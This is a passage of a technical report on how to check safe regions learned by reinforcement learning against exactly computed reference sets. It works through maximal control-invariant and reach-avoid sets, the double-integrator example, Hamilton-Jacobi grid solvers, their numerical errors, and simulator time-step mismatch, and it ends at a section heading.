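# Checking Learned Safe Regions in Reinforcement Learning Against Control-Invariant and Reach-Avoid Sets

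## What makes a state safe, and which sets serve as the correct answer?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to control a system such as a robot arm, a car or a drone, usually in simulation first. The *state* x is a short list of numbers that describes the system at a given moment, such as the position and speed of a car on a straight road. At each step the agent picks a *control* u (reinforcement learning papers say *action*) from a limited range, such as how hard to brake. The *dynamics* f, the physics of the system, then produce the next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). A *policy* π is a rule that turns each state into a control. After every step the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less,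 because a *discount factor* γ below 1 multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t.

Training an agent to maximize reward does not rule out crashes. A designer can subtract reward for collisions, but an agent that drives very well and crashes occasionally may still earn a high total. Researchers therefore also train a second function that labels every state safe or unsafe. A filter can use those labels to overrule the agent when its next move would lead to an unsafe state. The states labeled safe make up the *learned safe region*. The function is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights whether the labels are right.

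Control theory defines the correct label precisely, and for systems with few state variables a computer can work it out on a grid of states. In the simplest cases, a person can derive it on paper. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) compared the results of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with such analytic and numerical solutions. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares a learned region with a numerically computed one. The computed or analytic set is the *reference set*. Several different sets could serve as the reference set, and a learned region that matches one of them perfectly can look badly wrong when compared with another.

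### A car that has broken no rule yet

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an emergency-braking task. A car drives straight at a fixed obstacle and can decelerate by at most 10 m/s². The only constraint is that its distance to the obstacle must never fall below zero. Under full braking, a car travelling at v m/s stops in v²/20 metres, so a car at 20 m/s needs 20 metres.

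If that car is 15 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, it satisfies the constraint, but even with the brakes fully on it will hit the obstacle one second later at 10 m/s. At 17 m/s from the same spot, it would stop with about half a metre to spare. Safety therefore depends on speed as well as distance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) adds two other factors, the robot's orientation and the nearness of moving objects.

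The boundary d = v²/20 describes continuous motion. Yang and colleagues' simulation moves the car in steps of 0.1 seconds and holds its speed constant within each step, so from 20 m/s the simulated car needs 21 metres to stop instead of the 20 given by the formula. An exact boundary is exact only for the equations it was derived from, so if a learned function misses it by a metre, the cause may be a difference in equations rather than an error in learning.

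### Control-invariant sets, and why there is a largest one

To write the rule down, take a *safety margin* ℓ(x), a function that is zero or positive exactly at the states the rule allows. For the car, ℓ is the distance to the obstacle. The *constraint set* is

K = { x : ℓ(x) ≥ 0 },

and the *failure set* F is everything else. Both concern a single instant. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, stress that safety needs more: a set from which the constraints hold at all future times. The notion that delivers this is invariance. A set S is *control-invariant* if

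for every x in S there is an allowed control u with f(x, u) in S.

From every state in S, some control keeps the next state in S, so the system can stay in S forever. If S also lies within K, the system can start anywhere in S and never fail. For example, the set of all states in which the car is stopped in front of the obstacle is control-invariant, because zero acceleration keeps it stopped. Requiring the car to stay in this set would be very conservative, however, because it could never move.

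K always contains a largest control-invariant set because any union of control-invariant sets, finite or infinite, is also control-invariant. Each state in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, and some control keeps the system inside that set, hence inside the union. The union of all control-invariant subsets of K is therefore control-invariant, lies in K, and contains every other such subset. Legat and Jungers (2021) give this argument in *Geometric control of algebraic systems*, and *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) gives the matching result for systems with disturbances. For closed and bounded constraint sets, *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) obtains the largest set as the limit of a growing sequence of control-invariant sets.

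There is one correct answer when the sets can have any shape, because the argument relies on taking unions. Legat and Jungers point out that a maximal set may not exist if the sets must have a particular shape, such as an ellipsoid, because the union of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. One can then look for the ellipsoid with the greatest volume or the one that extends furthest in some direction, but these may differ.

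That answer is the *maximal safe set*, and it has a more direct description:

S* = { x : some choice of controls gives ℓ(x(t)) ≥ 0 for all t ≥ 0 }.

S* is the set of states from which some choice of controls keeps the system in K forever, and it is also the largest control-invariant subset of K. It is control-invariant because, if some choice of controls keeps the system in K forever from x, the remaining controls do so from the next state, which is therefore also in S*. It is the largest because the system can stay in K forever from any state in a control-invariant subset of K, so every such subset lies in S*.

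An agent has one policy, however, and the policy may be a poor one. The *policy's safe set* is

S^π = { x : ℓ(x(t)) ≥ 0 for all t ≥ 0 when π picks every control }.

The safe set of a policy π always lies inside S*, because S* contains every state that at least one policy can keep safe. The gap can be large. Yang and colleagues ran the braking task with model predictive control, a method that plans a few steps ahead, applies the first control of the plan and then plans again. When the planner checked the constraint over too few steps, some cars crashed from states inside the maximal safe set, because the planner did not brake until the obstacle came within its horizon. They also tracked a reinforcement learning policy during training and found that its safe set expanded between 50 and 10,000 training steps, although the road, the car and the obstacle stayed the same.

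So whether a state is safe depends on the policy. A network that perfectly learns the safe set of a half-trained policy still produces *false-unsafe* labels when measured against S*, meaning it calls some safe states unsafe. But it produces no *false-safe* labels, which call unsafe states safe and are the errors that lead to crashes.

Papers use different names for S*, and they don't all use "safe set" for the same set. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, call S* the safe set, or the viability kernel of K. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call S* the largest feasible set and use "safe set" for K, the states that are merely allowed at this instant. Yang and colleagues call S* the maximum endlessly feasible region. Others define S* as the complement of the states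 from which failure is inevitable. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, call those states the backward reachable set or tube of the unsafe set. A reader who assumes that Yu and colleagues use "safe set" as Hsu and colleagues do will mistake K for S*, and can then count a state as safe even though failure from it is inevitable.

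### The safety value

A yes-or-no label throws away how close the call was. The *safety value* keeps it:

V(x) = max over controls of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t)) ].

V(x) is the worst margin along a trajectory from x when the controls are chosen to make that margin as large as possible. If V(x) = 2, the best available trajectory always keeps a margin of at least 2. If V(x) = −3, even the best trajectory violates the constraint by 3 at some point. The maximal safe set is the set of states where the value is zero or positive, S* = { x : V(x) ≥ 0 }. Fixing the policy π removes the maximum and gives V^π, and S^π is the set of states where V^π is zero or positive.

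*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) also uses positive scores for success. Its result covers strictly positive and strictly negative values but leaves V(x) = 0 undecided, because a best control may not exist, only controls that come ever closer to the best. In the examples below a best control does exist, so a state with V(x) = 0 is safe with no margin.

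Sign conventions also differ between papers. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives failure states negative margins, as this report does. Yu and colleagues write the constraint as h(x) ≤ 0, and Hsu and colleagues define failure as g(x) > 0. In both of those papers, safe states therefore have zero or negative values, and the maximum and minimum are swapped. Setting ℓ = −h or ℓ = −g converts them to the convention used here.

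Two facts about V follow quickly. The minimum over time includes the present moment, so V(x) can never exceed ℓ(x). Derajić makes practical use of this: his networks learn only the nonnegative amount to subtract from the present margin, and whatever error a network makes in that amount, it cannot label the inside of a represented obstacle safe. The second fact is a recursion, which *CrossSafe* gives in this form:

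V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The value V(x) of a state is the smaller of the state's own margin and the highest value reachable in one step. If V(x) is zero or positive, some successor's value must be too, so the set of states with nonnegative value is control invariant. Grid solvers and learning algorithms both use versions of this equation.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, whereas the safety value takes a minimum. Solanki and colleagues identify this mismatch as the reason standard learning updates do not directly encode this kind of safety. Suppose a car's safety margin is 1 at 99 steps of a 100-step run and −5 at the other. The margins total 94 and average 0.94, but their minimum is −5, which means the car hit the wall. Yu and colleagues make the same criticism of limits on expected total cost, which spread the danger of one moment over a whole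 trajectory.

### The double integrator, solved on paper

The usual first test is the *double integrator*, a point moving along a line. Its state is a position p and a velocity v, and the agent controls its acceleration a. Yu and colleagues require both p and v to stay within ±5 and allow accelerations within ±0.5. They took their reference set from a numerical solver, although for this system the set can be written as a one-line formula.

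Suppose v > 0, so the point is moving right. Full braking at 0.5 brings it to rest after 2v seconds, over a distance of v²/(2 · 0.5) = v². No other control stops it sooner, so every trajectory from (p, v) reaches at least position p + v². If p + v² exceeds 5, failure is certain. If it doesn't, full braking keeps the position between p and p + v² while the speed falls, and once the point is at rest, zero acceleration holds it there forever. So for a state within the limits,

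when v > 0, the state is safe exactly when p + v² ≤ 5;

when v < 0, it is safe exactly when p − v² ≥ −5;

and when v = 0 it is safe. The speed limit turns out to be irrelevant. The box is only 10 wide, so a safe state has v² ≤ 10, which means a speed of at most √10 ≈ 3.16. Anything faster is doomed wherever it is.

The safety value comes out in closed form too. With the margin ℓ = min{5 − |p|, 5 − |v|}, a point with v ≥ 0 has

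V(p, v) = min{ 5 − p − v², 5 + p, 5 − v },

and for v < 0 one flips the signs of both p and v and uses the same formula. The first term is the margin at the far end of the braking run. The other two are margins at the start, which no control can improve.

| State (p, v) | Margin now, ℓ | Comes to rest at | Safety value V | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | safe |
| (0, 2) | 3 | 4 | 1 | safe |
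| (0, 3) | 2 | 9 | −4 | unsafe |
| (4, −3) | 1 | −5 | 0 | safe, just |
| (4, 2) | 1 | 8 | −3 | unsafe |
| (−5, 4) | 0 | 11 | −6 | unsafe |

The states (4, −3) and (4, 2) have the same present margin and opposite verdicts, although the safe one is moving faster.

The maximal safe set has an area of about 42.2, while the constraint set has an area of 100. At rightward speed v, for v between 0 and √10, the safe positions run from −5 to 5 − v², a length of 10 − v². Integrating over v gives (2/3) · 10 · √10 ≈ 21.1, and by symmetry, leftward speeds contribute the same area. A classifier that checks only whether the constraint holds now would label the whole box safe and be wrong on nearly 58% of it, and all of its errors would be false-safe.

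That percentage depends on the limits chosen. Legat and Jungers work out the same system by hand with position, velocity and acceleration all within ±1. Stopping from top speed then takes only half a unit in a box two units wide, and the maximal safe set fills 11/12 of the box. The naive classifier would be wrong on about 8% of the states it calls safe, so a learned region that is 92% accurate on this version does no better than a classifier that ignores braking. A score on the double integrator therefore means little unless the limits are reported with it. Their formula also fails in the larger box. It counts every state in which position and velocity have opposite signs as safe, which is correct in the small box. In the larger one, it would wrongly include (−5, 4), a state that starts at the left wall but is moving too fast to stop before the right one.

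The double integrator also shows how much the safe set depends on the policy. A policy that brakes fully and then stays at rest has a safe set equal to S*. A gentler policy that brakes at 0.25 needs a distance of 2v² to stop, and its safe set has area 29.8. This set's *coverage*, the fraction of the reference set that it includes, is about 71% for the reference set S*. A policy that always accelerates to the right has no safe states.

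### Reaching a goal without failing first

Many tasks ask for more than survival. A delivery drone that hovers forever is perfectly safe and of no use. For such tasks there is a *target set* T, with a function r(x) that is zero or positive exactly on it, and the reference becomes the *reach-avoid set*:

The reach-avoid set RA is the set of states x from which some choice of controls brings the trajectory x(t) into the target set T at some time τ, while keeping ℓ(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t ≤ τ.

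It has a value function of its own,

V_RA(x) = max over controls and τ of min{ r(x(τ)), min over t ≤ τ of ℓ(x(t)) },

which scores a trajectory by the worse of two numbers, how well it is inside the target at time τ and the smallest safety margin it met up to then. Hirsch and colleagues, who use the same construction with a time limit, note that one cannot in general restate the task of merely avoiding failure as a reach-avoid task. They propose a wider task that covers both.

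The reach-avoid set can differ from the overlap between the states that can reach the target and the states that can stay safe. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons for this, and the double integrator has an example of each.

The controls that keep a point safe may conflict with those that bring it to the target. Suppose the point starts at rest in the middle of the box, and the target is any position in the box with a rightward speed between 3.5 and 5. The point can stay safe forever by not moving, and it can reach the target by backing out well beyond −5 and then accelerating to the right. It cannot reach the target without leaving the box, because accelerating from rest to 3.5 takes 12.25 units of track and the box has only 10. The starting state is therefore in the overlap of the safe and reachable sets but outside the reach-avoid set.

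The opposite failure occurs when a doomed state can still reach the target in time. Suppose the target is the strip of positions from 4.5 to 5, at any allowed speed, and the point starts at (4, 2). The table lists this state as unsafe because the point cannot stop before 8. But the point reaches 4.5 before it crosses 5, and the definition of the reach-avoid set does not restrict what happens after that. The state therefore belongs to the reach-avoid set but not to the overlap.

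In a running example from Hsu and colleagues, a particle drifts upward at a constant rate, steers only left and right, and must reach a target box without hitting an obstacle or leaving a rectangular arena. The maximal safe set is empty because the particle can't stop rising and must eventually leave through the top, although the reach-avoid set is not empty. Scoring a learned reach-avoid region against the maximal safe set would therefore count every state it correctly includes as a false-safe error. Ignoring what happens after the target is reached can also be appropriate. Hsu and colleagues mention an autonomous vehicle that must not enter an intersection before reaching a state from which it is visible to conflicting traffic. This condition is meant to stop applying once the vehicle has met it.

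If the target is a control-invariant set inside K, the reach-avoid set lies inside the maximal safe set, because a system that reaches the target without failing can stay there. For the double integrator, the two sets are equal when the target is the set of all states at rest within the position limits, because the system can brake to a stop within those limits from every safe state.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses a related idea for a steered vehicle. The learned policy must bring the vehicle within a fixed time to a base set that has its own controller. The researchers lengthened that time from one second to three for the comparison with the maximal control-invariant set. On the double integrator, a point can reduce its speed by at most 1.5 in three seconds, so the states that can come to rest by that deadline cover an area of 27.75, about two-thirds of the 42.2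 that is safe with no deadline.

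## How are the exact sets computed, and how exact are they?

The double integrator is unusual because its maximal safe set can be written as a one-line formula. For most other systems, a program computes the reference set by storing the safety value on a grid of states and updating it repeatedly. The result is an approximation, although papers often call it exact or the ground truth. If a learned region differs from it by one percent, the error may be in either set.

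### Dynamic programming on a grid

The grid method turns the recursion for the safety value into an update. It starts from the present margin, V₀(x) = ℓ(x), and then computes at every grid point

V_{k+1}(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V_k(f(x, u)) }

until no value changes by more than a small tolerance. The next state f(x, u) rarely lands on a grid point, so the solver interpolates between the neighbouring ones. The states whose final value is zero or positive make up the computed safe set.

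Ignoring interpolation error, V_k(x) is the worst margin along the best k-step trajectory from x. Adding steps can lower this margin but not raise it, so the values never rise and the set shrinks towards S* from outside. For example, for the double integrator in the larger box, with limits of ±5 and time steps of 0.1 seconds, the state (0, 3) starts with a margin of 2. Even under full braking, the position crosses the wall at 5 after about two seconds, so the value turns negative on the 20th pass, and it settles at −4.15 on the 60th. A solver that stopped after 15 passes would wrongly classify this state as safe.

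The starting point matters too, because the recursion has more than one solution. Any constant below the smallest possible margin satisfies it but would label every state unsafe. Starting from ℓ leads to the largest solution, which is the safety value. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) draws on proofs that the recursion can also start from an older solution, such as one computed for a different wind. The result is then either exact or conservative. The recursion converges to the true value if it starts above that value everywhere, but may stop at a smaller safe set if it starts below.

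### The same update in continuous time

Let f now give the rate of change of the state, and let V(x, t) be the best achievable worst margin between time t and a final time T. Over a short interval Δt the update reads

V(x, t) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δt, t + Δt) }.

Expanding the last term to first order and letting Δt shrink gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality*,

0 = min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) }, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

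Here ∇V is the gradient, the list of V's slopes along each state variable. At every state, at least one of the two terms is zero. If the first term is zero, the worst moment is now and the value equals the present margin. If the second term is zero, the worst moment lies ahead, and the value stays constant along the best trajectory until then. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, note that if V converges as T grows, the time derivative vanishes and V depends only on the state.

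A hand calculation shows that the double integrator's formula passes this test. For a point moving right whose danger is the far wall, V = 5 − p − v². The gradient is (−1, −2v), the state changes at the rate (v, a), and their product is −v − 2va. Over the allowed accelerations, the product is largest at a = −0.5, where it is exactly zero, as the equation requires. The same calculation gives the best control, which Herbert and colleagues take to be the u that makes ∇V · f(x, u) largest. Here that is full braking. For a point that has just left the left-hand wall, V = 5 + p and the product is v, which doesn't depend on the acceleration. The gradient therefore doesn't favor any control, and it doesn't need to, because the point is already moving away from the danger.

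At the state (−4.5, 3), the point is half a unit from the left wall and will stop half a unit short of the right one, so the value is 0.5. The gradient of V is (1, 0) just to the left of this state and (−1, −6) just to the right. V therefore has a kink at this state, and the gradient that appears in the equation does not exist there.

If we ignore the equation at kinks, it can have too many solutions. For example, the tent 1 − |x| satisfies |V′(x)| = 1 between −1 and 1, with V = 0 at both ends, everywhere except at its peak. Away from their kinks, so do the upside-down tent and any other zigzag of slopes +1 and −1 that starts and ends at zero. Mathematicians select one solution by adding a small smoothing term, which removes the kinks, and then shrinking that term to zero. *The Python LevelSet Toolbox (LevelSetPy)* (2024) calls this the method of "vanishing viscosity". With the usual sign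 for the smoothing term, the limit is the tent, which is called the *viscosity solution*. *Contract2Reach* (2026) states that the viscosity solution for the safety problem is unique and equals the safety value, so a solver that converges to it has found the safety value, including its kinks.

### Reaching a goal, and closing in from the other side

Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, give the matching update for a target set with function r. Without discounting it is

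V(x) ← max over u of min{ ℓ(x), max{ r(x), V(f(x, u)) } },

starting from min{ ℓ(x), r(x) }. The inner maximum lets the trajectory either count the target as reached now or carry on, and the outer minimum charges it for the present margin either way. In continuous time the equation becomes

0 = min{ ℓ − V, max{ r − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f } }.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) solves an extended version that uses the opposite sign and allows a trajectory to break one of its constraints for a limited total time.

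Unlike the safety computation, the reach-avoid computation grows its set from inside. After k passes it has found the states that can reach the target within k steps, so stopping early produces false-unsafe labels. On the double integrator, with the target "at rest within the position limits", the two computations bracket the maximal safe set and converge to it. With three seconds of look-ahead, the reach-avoid set covers only about two-thirds of the maximal safe set's area, while the safety computation gives an area of 47.8, which is 13% too large. A longer horizon closes these gaps, but a finer grid does not. The slowest failures take 2√10 ≈ 6.3 seconds to appear, and beyond that horizon the two computations agree.

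### Solvers and what they cost

Two kinds of solver are commonly used to compute this on a grid. A *semi-Lagrangian* solver follows the dynamics for one short step from each grid point and interpolates the value where it lands. Solanki and colleagues wrote one for their comparison on the double integrator. A *level-set* solver works with the differential equation. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) describes one that estimates the gradient at each grid point from neighbouring values, picks the best control for that gradient and computes the resulting rate of change of V. It then adds *artificial dissipation*, a slight averaging between neighbours that keeps the calculation stable. The time step must be short enough that the state moves no more than about one cell per step, so halving the grid spacing also doubles the number of steps.

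The standard software for this is the Level Set Toolbox for MATLAB, usually with HelperOC, a wrapper that sets up control problems. Solanki and colleagues used both for their 501 × 501 grid. BEACLS reimplements them in C++ for graphics processors. Bui and colleagues consider BEACLS fast but hard to set up, and their own OptimizedDP has a Python interface. A newer package, *hj_reachability*, uses JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, and its PyPI page lists all four tools as inspirations. For grid computations, CMU Intent Lab's *Reachability Overview* points newcomers to either HelperOC with the Level Set Toolbox or OptimizedDP.

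All of them are limited by the size of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. The table compares these numbers with the grids that Bui and colleagues solved on a desktop processor with their first-order scheme. The memory figures assume eight bytes per number.

| State variables | Points at 100 per axis | Memory for one copy of V | Grid solved | Time |
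|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kB | – | – |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 MB | 100³ | 0.56 s |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 MB | 60⁴ | 19 s |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 80 GB | 40⁵ | 7 s |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 TB | 25⁶ | 24 h |

The times do not rise steadily, so they are a poor guide to how the required computation grows from one row to the next. The shrinking resolution is a better guide, since the six-dimensional grid has only 25 points per axis. Ganai and colleagues also put the practical limit of grid methods at six dimensions.

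Herbert and colleagues study a quadcopter with ten state variables. A grid with 50 points per axis would have almost 10¹⁷ points, and at their estimate of a millisecond per point, the computation would take about three million years. The model splits into three self-contained parts, two with four variables and one with two, so their separate solutions combine into the exact answer. Each four-variable part took about 1.6 hours. Solving first on a coarse grid and using the result to start the fine one cut this to under two and a half minutes. Most systems do not split this way. Instead of using a grid, Derajić searches a finite tree of extreme controls, such as full throttle or full brake. Combined with a neural network, this search handles systems with up to 13 state variables. The search's values are only approximate, so they can train a network but make a weaker reference.

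### Methods that err on a known side

For linear systems with linear constraints, the sets can be computed without a grid. Start with S₀ = K, and let S_{k+1} contain the states of S_k from which some control leads back into S_k. Each of these sets is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, which a computer can store directly. The sets shrink from outside, and if two successive sets coincide, that set is the answer for the discrete-time system. On the double integrator with steps of 0.1 seconds, in which the position advances by the old speed, each pass cuts two opposite corners of the box, adding one edge at each. The set stops changing after 63 passes, leaving a polygon with two curved-looking sides, each made of 63 short straight edges. In other systems the iteration may never stop, and then every set it produces is still too large. *Polyhedral Control Design* instead starts from a small control-invariant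 set and grows it, so any error is on the cautious side, making the set too small.

*Sum-of-squares programming* handles polynomial dynamics and constraints. It searches for a polynomial that satisfies the inequalities required for a safe set, and proves them by writing polynomials as sums of squares, which can't be negative. Tabbara and colleagues cite some methods of this kind that bound reach-avoid sets from outside and others that bound them from inside. The user can therefore choose whether the computed set errs by being too large or too small, but the size of the error depends on how well a polynomial of limited degree fits the true shape.

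*Viability algorithms* lay a grid over the constraint set and repeatedly delete the points that have no surviving successor. Tabbara and colleagues point out that at any finite grid spacing, the computed set may neither lie inside the true set nor contain it, and may include unsafe states. They say the same of the level-set solvers. Both methods converge to the true set as the spacing goes to zero.

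Their own method fixes this by treating each grid cell as a set of states. For every cell and control, they simulate one step from the centre, then draw a cube around the result large enough to contain the successors of every other state in the cell. A pessimistic computation assumes that the system lands in the worst cell this cube touches, and an optimistic one assumes the best. If the pessimistic value is positive, the whole cell is safe. If the optimistic value is zero or negative, the whole cell is unsafe, provided that the computation tries every available control. The remaining cells are undecided.

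One test of the method used a car with constant speed and limited steering that must avoid a round obstacle, on a grid of 120³ = 1,728,000 cells. The method certified 973,616 cells as safe and 464,032 as unsafe, leaving about 17% undecided. When one random state from each safe cell was simulated for 1,000 steps, every trajectory kept at least the guaranteed margin. Splitting the undecided cells reduces the undecided share. For reach-avoid problems in two to four dimensions, the method classified 88% to 98% of the state space with certainty. In five dimensions, it ran out of memory with 11.5% classified.

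On the reach-avoid version of the car problem, the method took under three seconds, while the standard level-set toolbox took 8,046. The two times are not quite comparable, because the toolbox solved the continuous-time problem over 25 seconds, while the faster method moved in steps of 0.3 seconds and allowed only three steering commands. Still, the result shows that certified labels need not take longer to compute than uncertified ones in three dimensions, which makes it harder to justify a reference with no error bound.

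### Spacing, smoothing and edges

Placing the boundary within one grid cell is good accuracy for a solver, but an error of that size can still change the computed set substantially. On the double integrator, the two curved sides of the maximal safe set have a combined length of about 21.5. With 101 points per axis the spacing is 0.1, so shifting both sides by one cell changes the area by about 2.15, or 5% of the set. With 501 points per axis, the change is 1%. In higher dimensions, a much larger share of the cells can lie at the boundary. If the safe set were a box that filled the grid, about 4% of its cells would touch the boundary in two dimensions with 100 cells per axis, compared with 41% in six dimensions with 24 cells per axis.

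The Crandall-Lions theorem, quoted by Tabbara and colleagues, bounds the error of a broad class of simple schemes by a multiple of √Δt, where Δt is the time step. Halving that bound means cutting the time step to a quarter, which, with the grid refined to match, takes 64 times the work in two dimensions and over 16,000 times in six. Actual errors are often smaller than the bound. More elaborate schemes are more accurate where the solution is smooth, but *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) notes that even high-order ones lose accuracy at the kinks and that the effect of refining the grid is hard to predict. Bui and colleagues compared two programs, OptimizedDP and the MATLAB toolbox, on identical grids. With first-order schemes the values agreed to within 0.00001, but with second-order schemes they differed by up to 0.25 on the four-dimensional grid. If such a difference fell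 near the set's boundary, the two programs would label some states differently.

These errors can make the reference set too large or too small, depending on the problem. Linear interpolation underestimates a surface that bulges upward, because a straight line between two points on the surface passes below it. The double integrator's safety value bulges upward everywhere, so interpolation lowers it and the computed set comes out too small. First-order dissipation has the same effect. Around an obstacle in open space, the margin is the distance to the obstacle. This surface curves the other way, so interpolation can raise the value and label unsafe states as safe. A solver that underestimates the safe set on the double integrator may therefore overestimate it on other problems. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) adds a buffer to its safety condition to account for interpolation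 error, because without one there is no strict guarantee on coarse grids or where the value changes steeply.

A grid is finite, so the solver also needs a value for trajectories that leave it. OptimizedDP extrapolates from the last few points. Solanki and colleagues move the state back to the nearest edge. Tabbara and colleagues count leaving the grid as failure, which is cautious but marks some safe states near the edge as unsafe. Their car has a minimum turning radius of 1, so when it faces the edge of the map from half a unit away, it counts as unsafe even though there is no obstacle ahead. If the learner's simulator has no such edge, a perfect learner will disagree with the reference all along the border. The double integrator in its box avoids this problem if the grid extends past the box, because leaving the box is a real failure.

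### A clock that ticks

The remaining error would persist on an infinitely fine grid. Most references come from continuous-time equations, while a reinforcement learning agent trains in a simulator that moves in steps. The simplest simulator uses the *forward Euler* rule, which advances the position by the old speed and then updates the speed:

p ← p + vΔt, v ← v + aΔt.

During braking the old speed is always the higher one, so the simulated point travels too far. With a deceleration of 0.5 the speed falls by Δt/2 per step, and a point at speed v needs 2v/Δt steps to stop. Adding up the distances gives

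Δt · [ v + (v − Δt/2) + (v − Δt) + … + Δt/2 ] = v² + vΔt/2.

The formula is exact when v is a multiple of Δt/2. Otherwise, at Δt = 0.1, its error is less than 0.001. The extra term is half a step's travel at the initial speed. The same term lengthened the stopping distance of Yang and colleagues' car from 20 metres to 21.

The simulator's maximal safe set is therefore smaller than the continuous-time set. At Δt = 0.1, a point moving right is safe when p + v² + 0.05v ≤ 5. The top safe speed falls from 3.16 to 3.14, and the area falls 1.2%, from 42.16 to 41.67. The state (−4, 3) lies exactly on the boundary of the continuous-time set, but in the simulator a point starting there reaches p = 5.15 even with the best possible braking, which is past the limit of 5.

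Other rules give other sets, even with the same step:

| How the simulator moves the point | Stopping distance from v | Area of maximal safe set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous time | v² | 42.16 | – |
| Forward Euler, Δt = 0.1 | v² + 0.05v | 41.67 | −1.2% |
| Forward Euler, Δt = 0.05 | v² + 0.025v | 41.91 | −0.6% |
| Speed first, then position by the new speed, Δt = 0.1 | v² − 0.05v | 42.67 | +1.2% |

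Swapping two lines of simulator code changes the correct answer by more than 2%. A simulator that integrates each step exactly, with constant acceleration within the step, has almost no gap.

Suppose a learner recovers the safe set of the forward-Euler simulator exactly. It covers 98.8% of the continuous-time set, and the states it misses count as false-unsafe errors even though they are unsafe in the simulator it trained on. Another learner that covers 100% has labelled some states safe from which the simulated point must hit the wall. This mismatch is harmless when learned regions are wrong by 10%, but it can decide which of two methods looks better when they differ by half a percentage point.

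A simulator that checks for failures only at each time step can also miss failures between steps. Tabbara and colleagues' car moves 0.3 units per step around an obstacle of radius 1.3, so on a straight path it could cut about 0.009 units into the obstacle between two checks. That is negligible here, but it might not be with a faster car or a thinner obstacle.

The best remedy is to compute the reference from the simulator's own step function, with the same Δt and the same list of controls. The discrete update at the start of this section does this without modification. Solanki and colleagues, for example, use a step of 0.05 seconds for both their grid solver and their learner, so mismatched time steps do not contribute to the difference they measure.

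### What to report about the reference

Readers can judge a comparison only if the paper states the equations, integration rule, time step and allowed controls for both the solver and the simulator. The paper should also report the grid's spacing, extent and edge treatment, the horizon or stopping tolerance, the solver used, and the order of its numerical scheme. A statement such as "we computed the ground truth with HelperOC" identifies only the solver.

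The paper should also estimate the error in the computed set. Solving the problem on two grids, one twice as fine as the other, shows how far the boundary moves, and this is easy enough in two dimensions that the paper should not skip it. Where a formula for the exact set exists, as for the double integrator, the solver's output can be compared with it directly. A small average error over all states is weak evidence that the boundary is accurate, because most states lie far from the boundary and nearly any solver gets those right.

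*HJ-Gauss* (2026), which estimates safety values by random sampling, proposes a stricter way to classify states. If the total error is at most E, a state counts as safe only when its computed value exceeds E and as unsafe only when the value is below −E. States in between are undetermined. The paper recommends this over an average "that flatters the interior". The rule also applies to a grid solver with a known error bound. On the double integrator, an error of 0.1 in V would leave a band undetermined, with an area of roughly 2.5, equal to about 6% of the maximal safe set's area. Inside that band, the reference cannot show that a learned region is wrong.

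## How can reinforcement learning learn these sets?

A grid solver needs the dynamics f and visits every grid point on every pass. A reinforcement learning agent has only *transitions*, records of the form "in state x, control u led to state x′", and updates its value estimates from a few of them at a time. Because it needs no grid, it can be tried on systems with far more than six state variables. The recursion for the safety value needs almost no change to work with transitions, but without further changes the learner can converge to a wrong answer. Most of the methods below change the recursion to prevent this, and some of these changes move the boundary of the learned region.

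### Why a large penalty is not enough

An alternative is to leave the learning algorithm unchanged and subtract a large penalty for crashing, but no fixed penalty is large enough for every delay before the crash. Discounting shrinks the penalty as the delay grows, while the rewards collected before the crash keep adding up. Suppose a careful policy earns a reward of 0.5 per step forever, and a fast policy earns 1 per step but is certain to crash after 200 steps, which ends the run and incurs a penalty P. With γ = 0.99, the careful policy's discounted total is 50 and the fast policy's is 86.6 − 0.134P, so the fast policy scores higher unless P exceeds about 273. If the crash comes after 400 steps, P has to exceed about 2,685.

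Hsu and colleagues call summed costs "proxies" for the property the designer wants, and in their tests a sum gave a decent region only when they chose the penalty well. The one exception is a reward that is negative inside the failure set and exactly zero everywhere else, because a total of zero then means that the trajectory never failed. One of the 2026 methods below relies on this.

### Why the undiscounted equation is hard to learn from

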